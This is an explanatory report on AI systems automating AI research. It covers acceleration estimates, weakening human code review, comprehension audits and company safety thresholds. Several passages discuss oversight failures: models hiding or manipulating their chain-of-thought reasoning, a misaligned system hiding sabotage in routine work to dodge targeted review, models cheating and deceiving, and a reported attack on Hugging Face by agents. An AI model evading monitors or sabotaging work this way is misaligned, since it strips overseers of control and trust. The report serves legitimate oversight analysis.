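The wording may have influenced respondents too. The survey's title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because programmers in its own experiments had struggled to do so.

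METR also had an objection that would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but progress could speed up dramatically before it can. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, the danger could arrive while the answer to Anthropic's question was still no.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's published evidence.

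Outsiders can't make the second of those checks on a model that a company uses only internally, so they have to depend on what the company shows them. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review. It allowed publication and redacted nothing, but readers have to take its veto power into account.

### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic has since set a threshold based on speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

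In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, according to Rodriguez. It did not report a doubling in September either. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times.

In November, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

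METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, the speed-up from AI alone would then be:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

This is still less than a doubling, so METR's central figures don't directly contradict Anthropic's earlier position. But the policy requires only that AI plausibly explain the increase, not that it account for all of it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

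METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, also looks back at the August decision. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The size of the acceleration is open to doubt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks also mostly measure tasks with clear answers. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison.

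Released models show no such change. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. This is evidence against an industry-wide acceleration, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's latest research, because companies now have internal models more capable than any they have released. METR's higher estimate depends on those internal models.

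Staff opinions are even less useful. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. By October, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and even if every answer were accurate, the company would speed up less than its individual researchers because of Amdahl's law.

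Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give rivals a roadmap. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement lends them some support because he has seen the internal data, but outsiders can't test his judgement or METR's.

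### Automation and human understanding

None of these figures measures whether people understand the research. Suppose two engineers each approve a change that Claude wrote. One could explain how it works and what might break, and the other approved it because the tests passed. The two changes would count equally towards Claude's share of the code, and both could come from work that Claude "leads". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a figure that distinguishes these two kinds of approval.

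Intervention rates come closer to measuring oversight, because a person who corrects an agent has noticed a problem. But a falling rate could mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the outcomes, and a session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session would therefore count as a success if both the user and the judge missed a subtle fault.

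Anthropic also asks whether another engineer could understand Claude's code and build on it. Many of its staff, though not all, think the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. Their opinions about readability don't show whether anyone has read the code. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

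A company could directly test how well its staff understand the changes they approve. It could choose merged changes at random, ask the people who approved them to predict how the code would behave under new conditions, and then run it to check their predictions. Repeating this every few months would show whether understanding was falling as AI's share of the work rose. Chan and colleagues have proposed measures of oversight, but companies decide what to publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

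## Human review under growing AI output

AI companies publish little about how well people check their agents' work, but open-source projects review code in public. Contributors propose changes through pull requests, which others can read, discuss and approve before someone merges them.

### Code review on GitHub

Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests to AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, across 224 organisations and 2,135 repositories. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents became common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

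By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had traces of AI use, such as the note that some coding agents add to their work. The true share of AI-written pull requests is probably higher, because many tools leave no traces.

| Source of the change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
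|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter. Their share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, so the least-reviewed work made up more of the total. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume and didn't check whether they used AI. Some of the drop to 20% comes from projects that became active later. In projects active throughout the study, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026.

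The review rate was about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use than for other changes. The main figures give every change equal weight, so the busiest projects dominate. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each project by its number of regular contributors, the gap disappeared, and both rates were 78% in June 2026. This suggests that a few very busy projects review AI work less often than other work, while a typical team reviews both about equally often.

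The fall in comments is harder to explain away. Compared with early 2024, reviewers wrote 54% fewer comments per 1,000 lines on changes without detected AI use, and 64% fewer on changes with it. Part of the decline comes from changes getting longer. Based on the study's totals, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10.

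Reviewers as a group wrote about twice as many comments on changes from ordinary accounts in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, but those changes contained more than four times as many lines. Part of that growth reflects the larger number of active projects in the later period.

Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read clean code carefully and have nothing to say, or an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the faults. The line counts include program-generated files, which nobody would normally read.

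Other studies of open-source projects have mixed findings on how much review AI-generated code receives. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without any explicit review. Among these, pull requests from contributors with little responsibility for the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those from humans.

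### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 and that company-wide trends account for the rest of the increase. The median code change got longer, so the developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

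The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner, as the numbers below show when scaled to 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| What people did with the change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
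|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Didn't review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. AI systems had reviewed many of those.

When people reviewed AI-written changes, they seem to have been at least as careful as with other work. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company had more trouble finding enough reviewers than getting them to take AI work seriously.

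The share of pull requests that the company eventually merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. The revert rate is more informative because a revert undoes an earlier change, usually one that caused trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI had filled the company's software with obvious faults, developers would have had to undo far more of its work. He and his colleagues also found that developers were not unusually likely to open a bug fix in the weeks after merging an AI-written change.

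But developers only revert a change once somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. A security hole that nobody has exploited doesn't affect the revert rate, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years. A constant rate also allows the number of faults to grow, since three times as many changes would mean roughly three times as many reverts.

An AI company would learn even less about its alignment research from the revert rate, because a mistaken result there can look like good news and nobody has an obvious reason to undo it.

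The company was unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on spending and many newer repositories. He and colleagues therefore treat the gain in output as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Review might hold up better at a company where output grows more slowly.

### Losing the skill to review

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues summarise Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" as arguing that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people's abilities decline. A programmer who writes code every day learns where mistakes tend to go unnoticed. If agents write all the code, the programmer gets less practice at the skill needed to check their work.

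Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this argument in randomised experiments. According to Anthropic, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The participants had to build two features with it and then take a quiz.

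Half the participants could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o for help, and the other half had only documentation and web search. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. The median completion time was about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

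Debugging is close to what a reviewer does, so this gap matters for oversight. But the experiment measured how well people learned something new in one session, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with existing skills that people stop practising. The experiment also used a chat assistant much weaker than today's agents. An engineer who hands an entire project to an agent may learn less than these participants did, or learn different things, such as how to spot a bad plan.

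Participants who asked the assistant for explanations or put conceptual questions to it showed a better grasp of the library than those who only asked for code. Shen and Tamkin found that participants who delegated the whole task gained some speed. Participants chose their own approach, so the difference in understanding may only reflect that more curious engineers asked more questions. Still, the result suggests that companies could slow the loss of skill by giving staff time to question the AI about its work. But an engineer who is expected to merge twice as many changes has a reason not to spend that time.

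The effect on a company could take years to appear. Its senior engineers learned their trade without AI and can draw on that experience when they review an agent's code. Their successors may review AI code from their first day at work, and nobody has yet followed such a group long enough to see how well they catch errors.

### A million lines of code

People can sometimes rely on work they haven't read. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, directed AI agents that moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and that Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

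*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an unofficial analysis of the project's history by kiriz, counts 1,009,257 lines of Rust and 6,755 recorded changes over 10 days. On the main branch of the work, agents recorded a change about every nine seconds. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, just to read the code.

Sumner could check the port in other ways because the original program still existed. A port is supposed to do what the old program did, so any unintended difference in behaviour is a fault. Most new software has no such reference to check against. The Rust compiler also rejects many kinds of memory error, except in sections that the programmer has marked "unsafe". Agents worked separately to remove these sections, which let the compiler check more of the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says the other methods included trial runs and adversarial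 review, in which reviewers try to find faults.

Anthropic has used the new version inside Claude Code since June 17. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that wasn't yet in any public release, which supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping the port.

Heavy daily use is a demanding test, and a badly broken port would have drawn many complaints. But Sumner works for the company that owns both Bun and the model. Also, a lack of complaints, like a flat revert rate, would not reveal a rare fault or an undiscovered security hole.

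### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. There was no old program to compare the results with. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

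According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean by late November. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, a day after releasing them, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

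Accounts differ on who found the faults. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit caught them, while Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the three withdrawals. If the audit caught the faults, OpenAI's checking works but finished a day too late, whereas if outsiders did, the company had left that part of the review to volunteers.

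The withdrawn and revised papers make up 2.4% of the release. The share with faults could be much higher, because experts have had little time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. One error can also affect several papers, as when a single wrong sign led to three being withdrawn.

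Lean removes much of this risk, but not all. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze, points out that readers still have to check for gaps, added assumptions, and differences between the formal statement and the paper's claim. For example, a Lean proof might cover only even numbers while the paper claims the result for all whole numbers. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the paper's claim could still be wrong.

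Another limit is that a proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but not that it is new or important. All ten results in OpenAI's earlier release, in August 2026, came with Lean proofs. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

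Readers also disagree about whether they can learn anything from the October manuscripts. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop". Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the release as the start of a new era. All three reactions could be reasonable, because a proof can be correct and important even if nobody can follow it.

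Checking the results takes people far longer than producing them takes the model. If 58% of the 372 groups have no Lean proof, about 216 remain to be checked. If an expert needs two weeks for each, that would take 432 weeks, or about nine working years, whereas the model took a few hours per result. Converting the remaining proofs into Lean, which AI can help with, would greatly reduce this work. People would then mainly have to check that each formal statement means what the paper claims.

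The success of the Bun port and the Lean proofs supports the view that people can safely rely on work they haven't read if they have an independent way to test it. The parts of AI research that resemble a port or a proof could grow enormously without overwhelming reviewers. An experiment on whether a model is honest has neither an earlier program to match nor a formal statement to prove, so it needs something closer to the two weeks of expert reading.

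### Whether a sample is enough

A company could read a random sample closely instead of reading everything badly, much as a factory tests some of its products. The chance of finding at least one faulty item depends on the share that are faulty, *p*, and the number of items checked, *n*:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a quarter of the items are faulty, 17 random checks find at least one with 99% probability. Bodkin and colleagues calculate the first three rows below, and the same formula gives the others:

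| Share of items that are faulty | Random checks needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 17 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 |

The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the amount of work. If a quarter of the changes are faulty, seventeen checks are enough whether the agents produce 1,000 changes or a million. Sampling is therefore a strong answer to the worry about volume, at least for common faults, because a manager can learn from a few checks whether the agents' work is generally sound.

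Checking a random sample of changes can reveal that some are faulty but leave most of the faulty ones in place. Suppose a laboratory's agents make 100,000 changes in a quarter and 0.1% of them, or 100, are faulty. Checking 4,600 at random would find four or five of the faulty changes on average and leave about 95. The laboratory would know it had a problem, but one of the remaining faulty changes might still corrupt the next model's training.

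The formula also assumes that a reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If reviewers miss half of them, the number of checks needed rises from 17 to 35, or from 4,600 to about 9,200. If reviewers can't recognise a fault at all, checking a larger sample won't reveal it.

Targeted checks can do much better than random ones. Suppose the riskiest 1% of changes contained half of all faults, and the overall fault rate were 0.1%. Then 5% of the changes in that group would be faulty, and 90 checks there would find at least one fault with 99% probability, compared with 4,600 random checks. Companies already know some useful warning signs, such as changes to security systems or to the code that trains models. It also helps to follow up on known faults. After someone found the sign error in one of OpenAI's manuscripts, it made sense to check the papers that depended on that manuscript.

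Targeted review works less well against a misaligned system that can recognize the warning signs, because it could place sabotage in work that looks routine. Random sampling could select any piece of work, so a company would want both kinds of check. Even then, it could miss a fault that is rare, well hidden and serious. Sampling is adequate when each missed fault does little damage, as with most software bugs, but much weaker when a single one could be disastrous.

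### Stopping work that nobody can explain

Bodkin and colleagues propose using samples to test the people in charge of the research as well as the research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it. If those people can't, the company has to stop the work until they can.

The procedure is similar to a doctoral student's oral examination:

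1. Auditors with inside access choose a piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method. It may include hundreds of agent runs.
2. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask how the work was done, why the team made its choices and how it could fail. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers.
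4. They give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal.
5. After a failure, the company pauses development of the work and the release of anything that depends on it. Repeated failures can force it to withdraw earlier releases.

Each important aspect of the work must have at least one person who can answer for it, so nobody has to know everything. The team also doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no expert fully can. The auditors check what the team understood when it approved the work.

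A fictional example in the proposal shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built software, mostly with AI, that compares versions of a model and promotes the best one. People have reviewed every change, and all the automatic tests have passed. The team's leader explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, the leader says the software leaves that run out of the ranking. The software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody at the meeting knows whether that has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

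An audit can also pass work that is wrong. In a second fictional case, an engineer discards a strange test result without good grounds, but he understands what he did and admits he can't justify it. He passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues want to measure lost understanding separately from bad judgement, so somebody else would still have to catch the bad judgement. Bad judgement was the main weakness of the AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected.

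No AI company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards are immature. They propose a three-month pilot at a leading company, with two outside auditors, at least 22 audits and no power to stop work. If 10% of the work would fail an audit, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot could show how much the process costs and whether two auditors reach the same judgment about the same team. If it found no problems, however, it couldn't show whether the staff understood everything or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

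Bodkin and colleagues expect the pilot to take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. At about 45 auditor hours each, 17 audits would take about 770 hours, which a large company could easily manage. The 4,600 audits needed to find a one-in-a-thousand failure would take more than 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. The method is therefore practical for noticing that staff have widely lost track of their work, but not for finding a rare fault.

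An audit with real consequences would also slow research down, because agents could work no faster than someone could follow. The slowdown is intended, but it gives companies a reason to weaken the standard when a rival is close behind. Auditors who depend on the company for fees or access may not want to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest having someone outside the company appoint the auditors and, eventually, introducing legal requirements.

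The test would be hardest to keep if AI research became too difficult for any employee to explain. Honest auditors would then have to fail the company's best work, even if it was correct. Managers could leave that work unused until people understood it, or exempt it and rely on whatever other checks they had.

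## What developers and researchers say, and the limits developers set

Managers deciding whether to use work that nobody can explain will consider how dangerous it seems. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic described the danger in unusually direct terms while both companies kept automating their research.

### What worries OpenAI

In September, OpenAI said it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It also said it can't assume that alignment research will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 but gives no date for the safeguards.

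In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains why monitoring is getting harder. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations. He thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI, so for now they have to watch what models do.

OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the text a model writes as it reasons. The company trains models on the results of their reasoning but tries not to train on the reasoning itself. If it penalized a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing it down.

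Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal activity will help.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses this kind of check when it adopts a form of reasoning that people can't read. Pachocki describes a more gradual loss, in which people can still read the reasoning but learn less from it about what the model is doing. This loss would be harder to notice, because the company never has to decide to give up readable reasoning.

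He concludes that no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for slowing AI progress. He believes progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He also thinks that this process, if unrestrained, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

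His other reason is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He doesn't show how he arrived at that timeframe.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying alignment on those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models sometimes cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

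This gives a slowdown a purpose, but how much a slowdown would help depends on whether lessons from today's models still apply to much more capable ones. In the experiments with automated researchers, methods that worked on small models sometimes failed on larger ones.

### The companies' reasons for continuing

An automated researcher could also do alignment research, which is one of OpenAI's stated reasons for building one. Pachocki points out that important safety methods have come out of general AI research. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when models began to reason in text.

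He considers defence the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to stop them in real time. Such AI could also help protect against other threats, such as engineered diseases.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The reasoning isn't completely circular, since attackers will have AI whatever OpenAI does. But it supports giving defenders the best available models more than it supports building the next generation faster, because attackers may soon steal the new models or get equally strong ones from a less careful developer.

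The companies also want to influence how others build AI. Pachocki says OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by working towards recursive self-improvement, although he doesn't think greatly accelerating research is the right collective choice in the short term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can push rivals towards safer practices, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

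Both men are therefore helping to speed up something they would like the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI has a team devoted to recursive self-improvement. In a job advertisement titled *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, the company sought people to build systems that would eventually conduct high-quality research themselves.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

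Pachocki and Amodei have seen unreleased models and internal research that outsiders haven't. Their companies also benefit when investors believe that AI is about to become extremely powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers thought the essay was marketing.

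Other outsiders doubt that the companies want to slow down. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. But the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, takes the warning seriously and thinks Anthropic has understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

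A company's commercial interest is a good reason to doubt its claims about how fast it is progressing, but a weaker reason to doubt an admission such as OpenAI's, which could frighten customers and lead to regulation. Still, a company that warns its product may become too powerful to control is also advertising how powerful the product is.

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and OpenAI has paused some training. Because these delays cost money, they are better evidence than the companies' statements, and they suggest that the companies are sincerely worried. But the delays are short compared with the year or two that Amodei says could make a large difference.

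### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked a wider group about the same risks. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

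The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research and whether companies would release such systems or keep them for themselves. They also asked about the risks and what anyone should do about them.

According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

The researchers had different concerns, so the figure of 20 doesn't mean that 20 of them expected people to lose control. The most common concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, which is closer to the argument about lost oversight. Six people raised the concern that power would concentrate in whichever company or country automated its research first.

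In 16 interviews, researchers doubted that progress would become explosive, because of technical limits such as a shortage of computing power. At least 11 of them must also have been among the 20 who saw a severe risk. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One company researcher predicted that once a model could evaluate its own answers, human time would stop limiting progress. At that point, research could also continue without people checking each step.

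### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work and that their managers encouraged it. A PhD student said academics who raise it risk being mocked as crackpots, and one company researcher thought people in universities avoid it for fear of losing funding.

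Each group had an explanation for the other's views. People from the companies said they had watched models overcome one supposed limit after another. Sceptics answered that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Some company researchers added that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. The disagreement doesn't show which group is right, because people chose their workplaces partly based on what they already believed and then learned from colleagues who agreed with them.

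The study is better at explaining why researchers disagree than at measuring how many hold each view. Only 14% of those invited took part, and some were chosen because they had written about recursive self-improvement. One author sorted the interviews into themes, and Claude classified the answers used in the charts. The counts also depend on how the categories are defined. The abstract reports that 17 of 25 people expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use, but when Field and colleagues classified the 20 clear answers about releasing such models, only half expected companies to keep them internal.

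The interviews are also more than a year old, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds. One company researcher suggested watching for METR's time horizon to reach 40 hours, which was then perhaps five doublings away. By May 2026, METR had measured at least 16 hours, at most a doubling and a half short. A professor said it would be a milestone if AI could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. The Bun port is about 100 times longer, although nobody has shown that every line is correct.

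### Doubts about red lines

Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. The researchers they asked were split, and even supporters of red lines saw problems with them.

A precise limit, such as a ban on systems above a certain test score, may miss the danger, because the score might have little to do with whether people can control the system. A broad ban on AI that improves itself would be hard to apply, since companies have long used software to improve other software. One company researcher thought checking compliance would be a nightmare, and some feared it would require intrusive surveillance.

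Timing is difficult too. A government that sets a limit too early may block useful research that turns out to be harmless, but if it waits too long, companies may already have crossed the limit. A former company researcher still saw some value in fixed limits, which he called "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. These reports would help governments notice a problem, but somebody would still have to decide when to act.

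### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies already have red lines of their own. Anthropic's is the doubling in the pace of progress that METR thinks it may have crossed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out the following thresholds for automated research in the versions of their policies from April and September 2025:

| Threshold | What has to happen | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
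| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Strengthens security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or progress that took a given time in 2024 takes a fifth of that time for several months | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Reviews the safety case before release or large-scale internal use, with stronger security recommended |
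| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can fully replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | Carries out the same review, with still stronger security recommended |

These thresholds differ widely. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's fivefold one. At five times the old pace, a developer would make as much progress during a three-month safety review as it used to make in 15 months.

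The thresholds also measure what AI can do or how fast research moves, so a company could stay below all of them while its staff approved work they couldn't explain. Comprehension audits would test for that directly.

The companies have tightened some rules and loosened others. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's rules extended safety reviews for automated research to large-scale internal use, which matters because a model can do AI research for months before any release. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

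In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its central promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that the new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it much less constrained by its own rules. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping while others continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

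Pachocki wants governments or independent auditors to enforce such policies on every company. Companies would then have less reason to weaken the policies, since none could gain an advantage by setting itself an easier standard.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which he doesn't think must happen strictly in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

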